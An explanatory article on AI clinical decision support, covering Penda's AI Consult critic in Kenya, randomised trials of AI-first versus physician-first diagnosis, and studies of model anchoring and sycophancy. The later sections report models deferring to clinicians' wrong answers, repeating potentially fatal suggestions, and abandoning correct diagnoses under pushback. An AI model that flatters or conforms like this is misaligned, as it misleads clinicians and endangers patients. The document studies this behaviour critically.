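Penda first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient, and taking them back was uncomfortable. Penda then had the check run on each field as the clinician left it, so comments arrived earlier, when the plan was easier to change. This didn't help clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

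Checking too early also caused problems. In testing, a red alert about an earlier stage could appear while a clinician was halfway through the notes. Clicking to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes field, which triggered a check of the unfinished notes and another red alert. The engineers had to stop those clicks from triggering checks. They also added the green tick, because clinicians who saw no alert had been waiting in case one appeared.

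Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it found that slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, would have delayed the feedback too much. When half the clinicians began using the tool at the same time, GPT-4o's answers also arrived late, so the engineers rewrote the software until they came back in under three seconds on average.

Penda set the thresholds for each colour in the prompt, the written instructions the model receives with every record. The prompt also includes information about diseases in Kenya, summaries of guidelines and examples of red, yellow and green responses. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, warranted a red alert because so much of the diagnosis depends on them. At first the model also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues considered these alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would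 have required clinicians to document far more than they usually did, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Early on, the model also mistakenly raised alerts when children's blood pressure was missing, although Penda's clinics do not routinely measure it in children.

These adjustments show that the people who deploy a critic can set much of its standard. Penda could have kept the stricter threshold for histories on medical grounds, but clinicians might then have stopped reading the red alerts, as doctors did with older systems that produced too many alerts.

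### The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the background version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and OpenAI and Penda staff wrote most of the paper.

The main comparison covers visits from 1 March onward, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated records from a random sample of 5,666 visits across the whole study. They did not know that the study concerned an AI tool or which clinicians had used it. The approximate error rates in this table are calculated from the paper's figures for the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

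| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Investigations (tests) | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

An analysis that allowed for differences between clinicians and clinics gave similar reductions for diagnosis and treatment, and a smaller one, 25%, for history-taking.

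The physicians found a clinically meaningful error in more than half of all treatment plans, so either care at these clinics was poor or the physicians applied a strict standard. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that the high starting error rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported benefit. A strict standard would inflate the estimate that AI Consult could prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000, though it would not necessarily exaggerate the percentage reductions.

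The physicians also agreed with each other only moderately well. When two rated the same diagnosis, their scores on a five-point scale were within one point 69% of the time. Random disagreement of this kind would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so it doesn't explain the result.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. As with AsthmaCritic, some of the improvement may therefore be better record-keeping. This probably affects history-taking most, where the reduction was largest. Better record-keeping is a less plausible explanation for the fall in wrong medications, since clinicians in both groups had to record what they prescribed.

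Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because patients given inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate medication (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

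The median visit was also longer with AI Consult, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it, a considerable difference in a busy clinic.

### Alerts left in red

Penda tracked whether clinicians acted on red alerts by measuring the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was still red. If a clinician changes the record after a red alert, GPT-4o checks it again, and the colour will probably improve. Penda also ran the model silently for clinicians without the tool and recorded the alerts they would have seen, so it could calculate the same rate for both groups.

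At the start, the left-in-red rate was 35–40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts and thought they were generally good, so they began to promote the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained how they used it, and training sessions included cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Managers also coached individual clinicians and told each one how their rate ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

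The benefits seem to have grown at the same time. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool in the first month (95% confidence interval, 3.0% higher to 11.1% lower) and 12.7% lower in the main period. The reduction in diagnostic errors rose from 6.4% to 16.0%. Errors in ordering tests did not follow this pattern. The estimates are uncertain enough that some of the apparent growth may be due to chance.

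Promotion may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed the slow responses and adjusted the prompt during the first month. These changes came so close to the promotion that the study can't separate their effects. At first, the alerts also did not always appear. One infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in this period. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

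The left-in-red rate also has an obvious weakness as a target. A clinician can clear an alert by treating the patient differently or by rewording the note, and a manager who ranks people by the rate rewards both. Korom and colleagues therefore compared the final colours with the physicians' ratings:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
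| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours clearly carried information about diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests, where error rates were about 30% whatever the colour. Physicians found a meaningful error in about a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatment plans that ended with a green tick, so clinicians who took green as approval would have been wrong quite often. More than half of the diagnoses left in red had no such error. Clinicians had probably considered and rightly rejected some of those alerts, so the figure overstates how often red alerts in general were false alarms.

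Penda's safety reports include three cases in which the critic missed an error. It did not suggest a safer alternative when a clinician misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, when another prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, or when a third overlooked a positive test for a stomach infection. The investigators found no case in which its advice caused harm.

### The 2026 randomised trial

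*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics, and each patient belonged to the group of the officer who treated them. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

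The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know each patient's group called patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians then judged the reported events.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%), but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rare events, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks, so 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures with the tool after adjustment.

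The two results can point in opposite directions because the adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between officers. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both of two clinics:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) |
| Without the tool | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

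Failures are more common at Clinic A, perhaps because its patients are sicker, and most patients there happen to see an officer who has the tool. Combining the clinics' results therefore makes the tool look slightly harmful. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The real trial had this kind of imbalance. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but only 8.6% of those in the other group. Another, Pipeline, supplied 1.9% and 13%, respectively. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse than it was. A few officers with many failures could have a similar effect, because they weigh more heavily in a raw count than in an analysis that groups patients by officer. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, so these causes are likely but not established.

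The adjusted estimate is the better one, but its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so it doesn't show that the tool worked. NPR's report of a "23% decrease in treatment failures" correctly adds that the decrease was not statistically significant, but a reader could miss that the patients with AI Consult did not actually have fewer failures.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a very ambitious target for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Fourteen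 days may also be too short. If Njeri had sent the baby with the heart defect home, his cold might have cleared up by then and the visit might have counted as a success.

The trial found clearer improvement in the records. An expert panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and their ratings favoured AI Consult on diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), treatment plan (1.71) and completeness of the notes (1.68). If 70% of treatment plans had been appropriate without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 80% were appropriate with it.

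That would still be a worthwhile gain, but the more specific measures of care hardly changed. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it, and officers were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly. The tool also did not clearly change how often they diagnosed or treated high blood pressure, or how often they diagnosed malnutrition in young children. Some of these groups were small, but the contrast still makes it more likely that part of the improvement in the ratings came from better notes.

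In the trial, antibiotics cost about 15 US cents less per patient with AI Consult, and running the model cost 4 cents. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes seen in the earlier study did not recur.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

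That last figure looks like the share of overrides that were mistaken, but it covers all 1,000 decisions, including those to follow the advice. The trial's flow diagram gives counts for each path. Matched to the published totals, they come out as follows:

| Officer's response to the advice | Alerts | Judged unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 15 (8%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 487 (85%) |
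| Not followed | 232 | 214 (92%) |
| All | 1,000 | 716 (71.6%) |

The clearest cases of underreliance are the 214 red alerts (21% of all red alerts) in which an officer rejected the advice entirely and the panel saw no good reason for it. Most of the unjustified decisions were partial responses, which are harder to interpret because the article does not define them. They might include an officer who changed the drug but did not order a recommended test, or one who only added a line to the notes. Counting all the unjustified partial responses as underreliance would bring the total to 70%.

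The panel's judgement has limits too. An officer may have had an unrecorded reason for rejecting advice, such as a drug being out of stock or a patient being unable to pay for a test. Reviewers who have just rated advice as sound are also likely to disapprove of anyone who departed from it. Still, the panel called more than nine in ten outright rejections unjustified, and unrecorded reasons would have to be very common to explain most of them.

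Older prescribing systems gave many useless alerts, but the panel found little wrong with this advice. Still, safe and appropriate advice isn't always worth acting on. Njeri finds AI Consult's recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are seldom wrong. In the earlier study's survey, one clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

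Individual clinicians also differed from the average. In the 2025 study, the clinicians best at resolving red alerts left 20% of their visits in red at the start and almost none at the end. The worst tenth became worse again towards the end, despite the coaching. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged. If they had stopped reading the advice, improving it would do little to help them.

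OpenAI concludes from the Kenyan work that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". Officers left much of the sound advice in red alerts unused, which supports this conclusion. But a third of the treatment plans that received a green tick still contained an error by the physicians' standard, and a stronger model than GPT-4o might catch more of those.

### Learning and the loss of skill

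If clinicians learn from the critic's comments, they should make fewer mistakes before it comments. To look for this effect, Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits that "started red", meaning that the first check of at least one category was red. Among clinicians with AI Consult, this share fell from 45% to 35% during the study. It stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group, where the tool generated alerts but nobody saw them. A change in the patients or the model should have affected both groups, so the difference probably came from using the tool.

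First alerts about treatment also fell, by 10 to 15 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because AI Consult has already commented on the history and the diagnosis by the time a clinician chooses a treatment. A clinician might choose better drugs only because those comments improved the diagnosis. First alerts about the history fell too, and earlier comments are less likely to explain that drop because the history comes near the start of the visit.

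It is less certain whether the clinicians became better at examining patients or learned what a note must include to avoid criticism from GPT-4o. One clinician said the tool "sharpens my skills", but either kind of learning could feel like that. The habit of recording vital signs every time would be useful in both cases.

The study also didn't measure how clinicians performed once the tool was gone, which is the main question about deskilling. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills. They cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, which reported a risk of deskilling after exposure to AI among doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel).

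The two findings are compatible. AI for colonoscopy typically marks possible growths on the video while the doctor is still searching, so the doctor may get less practice at finding them unaided. A clinical officer at Penda has to write something before AI Consult can comment, and so keeps practising. This is a reason to expect less deskilling from a critic, but not evidence of it. Clinicians who know that a check will follow may also examine patients less carefully, and ten or eleven weeks is a short time to lose a skill. The colonoscopy study was observational, so it can't rule out that something else changed in the clinics.

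Penda could test this fairly easily, because its software can already run the model without showing the alerts. If Penda hid the alerts from experienced users for a month and their started-red rate stayed low, that would suggest they had kept what they learned. If the rate rose above that of clinicians who had never used the tool, that would suggest they had come to depend on it.

### No proposing version to compare with

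The 2025 study and the 2026 trial both compared AI Consult with ordinary care. Neither tested a design in which GPT-4o proposed a diagnosis and treatment first, so their results don't establish whether officers would have done better with one. The closest Penda had come was an option in the old on-request version that returned a management plan for the diagnosis in the notes. Obong'o and colleagues report that this option accounted for 23% of all uses of the button, but they did not compare the decisions that followed with those made after a critique.

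The comparison would be especially informative at Penda because officers so often left their plans unchanged. When an AI critiques a plan, a clinician who does nothing keeps their own version, including any mistakes the AI correctly pointed out. If the AI drafted the plan instead, accepting it would be easiest. That would probably reduce the underreliance seen with the red alerts, but officers would be more likely to let the model's mistakes through.

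## Doctor first or AI first: a diagnosis trial

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians diagnose better when they see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Some of the 70 American physicians in the trial read diagnoses from OpenAI's GPT-4 before answering. The others answered first, then read GPT-4's diagnoses and a critique of both sets.

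The trial followed a disappointing result from 2024, when Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians might have written poor prompts, or stuck to their first ideas and dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations. The 2026 trial, which involved some of the same researchers, set rules for how the physician and GPT-4 would exchange opinions instead of leaving it to each physician.

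### What each group saw

The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, list five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and suggest seven next steps. It then had to combine its analysis with the physician's in a table that showed who had suggested each diagnosis, with a short critique of the evidence for and against it. The idea of critiquing the physician's reasoning came partly from older programs such as ATTENDING. After reading the table, physicians could discuss the case with GPT-4 before submitting their final answers.

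In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into the system and read GPT-4's diagnoses and next steps before answering. The combined table was optional. In the AI-second group, physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, a database of medical research. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read GPT-4's own analysis and the table, and kept or revised their answers.

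Both groups therefore received a complete set of diagnoses from the AI. The AI-first group started with the AI's proposal and could also get a critique, while the AI-second group drafted a plan and then received a proposal and a critique together. The trial can show whether the order mattered, but not how physicians would have done with a critique alone. In 10% of the AI-second cases, GPT-4 failed to produce the combined table, so those physicians did not receive the part of the design most like a critique.

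Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients, and the researchers had never published them, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group completed 108 cases, and the 43 in the AI-second group completed 146. Physician graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing where it came from. Fifteen points were for naming three plausible diagnoses and giving the evidence for and against each. The other four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions.

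### The scores

| Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than physicians did with ordinary resources. The AI-first group did 3.0 percentage points better than the AI-second group (95% confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6; p = 0.22). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Given the interval, AI second is unlikely to have been much better overall, but AI first may have had a useful advantage.

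The paper gives the score for GPT-4 alone as 87% in its results and 90% in its summary. The 90% is probably the median, which the paper gives elsewhere as 89.5%, rounded up. The 87% is an average, so it is the right figure to compare with the physicians' scores in the table, which are also averages. It comes from only 30 GPT-4 answers, five for each case. GPT-4 offered seven next steps without ranking them, and the graders counted the first three.

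The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group (p = 0.026), or about a third of a point out of four, on the clinically actionable decisions, which are the final diagnosis and the next steps. This difference is the trial's best support for putting the AI first, because those decisions are what would affect a patient. The groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

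It is still fairly weak support. The main analysis allowed for differences between physicians and between cases, but this comparison used a simple t-test, which does not. If a few strong physicians happened to be in the AI-first group, each of their cases could count as separate evidence. The researchers also assigned whole sessions of up to five people to one order or the other, which makes an uneven split more likely. Fifteen of the 27 AI-first physicians came from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, compared with 15 of the 43 in the other group. The two groups' skill can't be compared because the AI-first physicians never answered without help.

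However, an advantage for AI first would not be surprising on these cases. GPT-4 alone scored higher than physicians using ordinary resources, so physicians who were strongly influenced by its answers would usually have improved their scores. The same influence would have lowered their scores on cases that GPT-4 often got wrong. The trial did not compare the two orders separately for right and wrong advice, so it provides little evidence about overreliance.

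Neither group did better than GPT-4 alone. This doesn't show that physicians are dispensable, because somebody had already done much of a physician's work by taking the history, examining the patient and choosing the tests before each case was written. A case that already reported a heart murmur, for example, could not have tested the kind of help that AI Consult gave Vyonne Njeri.

### Fifty-two improvements and twelve losses

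The AI-second group's first drafts make it possible to see how individual physicians changed their minds. After they read GPT-4's analysis and critique, their scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases in the group, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

The gains were also larger than the losses. Eight cases went from no points to all four, while 11 of the 12 that got worse lost a single point. Physicians gained 102 points and lost 13, a net gain of about 0.6 points per case. Sixty-one of the first drafts already had full marks, so only about 85 could have improved. Roughly three in five of those did.

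The American physicians responded to advice much better than the Kenyan clinical officers, who left many sound recommendations in red alerts unused. But the Americans worked in a very different setting, with no patient waiting and a procedure that required them to reconsider every answer.

The scores also don't show how dangerous the 12 losses were. Losing one point might mean choosing a slightly less useful test or giving up the correct diagnosis for a merely plausible one. Everett and colleagues say a proper safety assessment would need to estimate how often such losses occur and how likely they are to harm a patient.

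The 75% score for ordinary resources also came from these first drafts, so the AI-second result compares the same physicians before and after they saw the AI's opinion. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, and the trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. Physicians might also have taken less care over a draft they expected to revise, but this probably had little effect, because physicians without AI had scored about the same on these cases in the 2024 trial.

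Everett and colleagues attribute the better results in the new trial to the collaborative design, since GPT-4 alone scored about as well in both trials. This is plausible but goes further than the evidence, because no group in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4. The physicians were also more familiar with such tools by then, with 8% never having used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024. A facilitator also showed them how to paste in the whole case, which may have helped as much as the critique did.

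### Does answering first protect the physician?

Everett and colleagues suspected that physicians who read GPT-4's diagnoses first anchored on them, but the trial did not measure this.

Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found clearer benefits from having physicians answer first. They had physicians think aloud while making diagnoses under three conditions: with AI advice after an initial diagnosis, with AI advice alongside the clinical information, and with no AI. Physicians who received the advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and their confidence best matched their accuracy. Those without AI did worst on both measures.

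The spoken comments help explain the result. Physicians who had already made a diagnosis considered the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the AI's reasons. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their own diagnosis. Similarly, pilots in the flight-planning experiment who drew their own routes noticed details that others overlooked.

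A mammography study found much less difference between the two orders. The trade-press article *AI can mislead radiologists*, from AuntMinnieEurope, describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and changed their reading to match it in 33.9% of cases when they saw it afterward.

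These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some radiologists who saw the AI's rating first might have made the same mistake unaided. Even so, the second figure shows that a first draft gave limited protection, as it did for the military planners who used Weasel. Both rates fell by roughly half when the radiologists also saw heat maps of the image areas that influenced the AI. But they always used the heat maps in their last round of readings, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

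A physician who moves towards the AI's answer may be right to do so. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts' final estimates moved on average about halfway from their own first estimate to the AI's, and further under time pressure. A halfway estimate is sensible if the expert and the AI are about equally accurate and tend to make different errors, but less so if the expert's estimate influenced the AI's.

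### GPT-4 anchored on the physicians' answers

During the diagnosis trial, the facilitator noticed signs of this problem in the transcripts. GPT-4 was instructed to conduct its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input", but in the AI-second group, the analysis it presented as independent often looked a lot like the physician's.

To check, the researchers sampled 29 AI-second cases and matched them with 29 AI-first cases. They counted how often GPT-4's list contained all three diagnoses that an AI-second physician had written. The AI-first lists served as a control, because GPT-4 had produced them without seeing any physician's answers.

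| All of the physician's items appeared in GPT-4's analysis | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Next steps | 24% | 52% |

The sample covered only two of the six patients, and the researchers planned the check after seeing the transcripts. But the difference in diagnoses, roughly 1 case in 29 compared with 14 in 29, is too large for chance to explain. Two physicians who read the same case may well think of the same diagnoses, but the control accounts for this.

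The failure is fairly easy to understand. A language model produces each word from all the text it has been given, and the physicians had pasted in their answers along with the case. Telling the model to ignore the answers does not remove them from that text. A person who has read a colleague's diagnosis also has trouble ignoring it, but software can avoid the problem by withholding the answers from the model.

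This matters because the physician will naturally treat the model's agreement as confirmation. In an invented example, a physician's leading diagnosis is right 70% of the time. An independent model agrees with 85% of the right diagnoses and 10% of the wrong ones, so its agreement raises the chance that the diagnosis is right to 95%. A model that has read the physician's answer agrees with 95% of the right diagnoses and 50% of the wrong ones, so its agreement raises the chance to only 82%, and it misses five times as many of the physician's errors.

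Model anchoring could therefore explain why the AI-second group did no better than the AI-first group, even if drafting first helped the physicians think. GPT-4 may have offered fewer ideas that were new to them. The trial can't confirm this, because the researchers counted overlapping diagnoses but did not measure whether GPT-4's lists were less accurate when it was given the physicians' answers first.

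### When the physician is wrong

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect on accuracy. They first reran the trial's cases on GPT-4o, using 67 sets of physicians' answers and repeating each run 20 times. When GPT-4o was given a physician's answers, the share of its lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the physician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%, so the sampled transcripts had not exaggerated the effect.

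The researchers then tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The versions differed mainly in how much reasoning they did before answering. Each version diagnosed the cases alone, then with a list of diagnoses from the published expert discussion, and then with the same list minus the correct diagnosis. In all three conditions, the researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently.

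When the expert list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often, on average, than when they worked alone. Some of that gain must come from copying. When the expert list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often than alone, and 14 of the 21 versions did significantly worse. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, lost almost nothing.

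A critic is most useful when the physician has missed the right diagnosis, which is also when anchoring does harm. A team that tested a critic only on good plans could easily overlook this harm, because reading a good plan makes the model's own answers look better.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Lopez and colleagues wrote next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose, and clinicians rated the harm each could cause. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

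### Sycophancy and stubbornness

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user whether or not the user is right. Developers train many models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Lopez and colleagues distinguish sycophancy from the copying they measured. A physician can see a model concede during an argument, but can't easily tell that a diagnosis in a supposedly independent list came from the physician's own notes.

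Newer models are still vulnerable to both kinds of influence. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 dental and facial radiology cases. Without a hint in the prompt, the models diagnosed 53.5% to 65.0% of cases correctly. When they were told that a specialist favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell to between 28.5% and 44.0%.

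The researchers chose plausible wrong diagnoses, so some deference to a specialist was reasonable. They also left the models' extra reasoning features off, which may have made the models easier to mislead. However, after the false specialist opinion, the models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so it did not help identify when they had been misled.

One exchange in the diagnosis trial shows why a model's agreement is hard to interpret. GPT-4 had described a patient as having a fever, and a physician in the AI-first group pointed out that there was no fever in the case description. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. GPT-4 immediately accepted the correction. It was right to, but a model that accepts every correction would have done the same.

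Lopez and colleagues tested this by having each model choose a final diagnosis and then presenting a written argument against it. The argument favoured the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
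| GPT-5 with the most reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |

GPT-4o's agreement carried almost no information about who was right. More reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead, but also much harder to correct. A critic that behaved like GPT-4o would withdraw sound objections as soon as a physician defended the plan. One that behaved like GPT-5 with more reasoning would often keep objecting after the physician had correctly explained why the plan was sound, which could easily cause alert fatigue. This second critic would still score very well on a test that measured only how often a model gives in to users.

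### Keeping the second opinion independent

The simplest remedy is for physicians to ask for the AI's diagnoses before entering their own reasoning, which Lopez and colleagues recommend for models that readily conform. But physicians who read those diagnoses straight away may anchor on them.

Software could avoid both problems by running the model on the case alone and hiding its answer until the physician has written a draft. In the trial's AI-second order, GPT-4 saw the physician's opinion before giving its own, but it didn't have to see that opinion for the physician to go first. ONCOCIN's critiquing version worked out its own treatment before comparing it with the doctor's. A modern system could do the same with two requests to the model, one for an independent diagnosis and one for a critique.

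The second request would still expose the model to the physician's reasoning. Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring can return whenever a model combines the two opinions. The physician should therefore see the model's independent answer as well as the combined version. Otherwise the model could drop a correct diagnosis while combining them, and the physician wouldn't know it had been on the list.

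Another remedy is to tell the model that the plan may be wrong. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. Without this statement, GPT-5 with no extra reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of its lists when working alone and 65.1% after reading a flawed plan. The statement closed that gap and did not reduce the benefit of reading a good plan. Since the researchers added the same words to good and bad plans, a hospital could have its software insert them automatically. But the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps.

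Running the model several times also helps. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs, the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, while 73.1% of the helpful steps remained. Filtering works less well when a model consistently makes the same mistake, because every run uses the same flawed plan. GPT-4o still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps after filtering.

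These tests measured what models wrote, and no physicians had to decide how to act on it. A more independent model would probably disagree with physicians more often, and some of its objections would be false alarms. The benefit to patients would depend on how well physicians could tell valid objections from false alarms. Yin and colleagues found that physicians did this better after making their own diagnosis.

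## Experiments that vary the AI's role for the same decision

Every physician in the diagnosis trial could see a full set of diagnoses from GPT-4, so the trial couldn't test how people decide when the AI responds to their reasoning without offering an answer. A few experiments have tested this by keeping the decision the same and changing the AI's role. They are directly relevant to human agency because the AI's role affects how much of the plan the person has to form.

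### An investment task with two assistants

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to invest money for a fictional client, a rather cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio for about ten years. Participants chose from 31 exchange-traded funds, each of which holds shares in many companies. They built a first portfolio without AI, then revised it twice, once with each of two assistants, in random order. Before each revision, the scenario moved forward two years, and participants read invented market news and received more money to invest.

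Both assistants ran on GPT-4o. RecommendAI was a button that returned two to four funds to invest in, with reasons. ExtendAI asked participants to write down the trades they planned and why, then returned their text with comments in bold after each point. One participant planned to put $2,000 into a technology fund "because of the AI boom". The comment warned that the fund depended heavily on a few large companies and suggested balancing it with other sectors or regions. The researchers instructed ExtendAI to avoid recommending particular funds.

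| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Score on a workload questionnaire | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Felt confident in the decision | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |
| Said the assistant gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
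| Said the assistant was helpful | 71% | 81% |

Portfolios became more diverse with both assistants. ExtendAI did slightly better at spreading money across countries, and RecommendAI did slightly better across sectors. These differences are tentative because results varied widely from person to person and the researchers ran no significance tests. The researchers instructed ExtendAI to consider how each fund spread its money across sectors, companies and countries, but they mentioned diversification to RecommendAI only in the description of the client. This may explain part of ExtendAI's advantage.

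The difference in how many funds people examined fits the result for the airline pilots, who noticed more when they had to draw the route themselves. Participants had to look through the funds before they could write a plan for ExtendAI, but they could press RecommendAI's button straight away.

Reicherts and colleagues suggest that the drop from 86% confident to 43% satisfied may reflect overreliance on RecommendAI. That is possible, but satisfaction depended on prices the researchers had invented, so participants could have been dissatisfied with a sensible investment because it lost money.

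### What the investors said about insight and control

In interviews, several participants said that RecommendAI led them to funds they would not have considered. ExtendAI more often exposed gaps in plans they already had. One man had meant to buy only one of two biotechnology funds until ExtendAI pointed out that they had different focuses. Others found that ExtendAI stayed too close to their own ideas. One dismissed its comments as "direct feedback on my flawed suggestions" and wanted fresher input.

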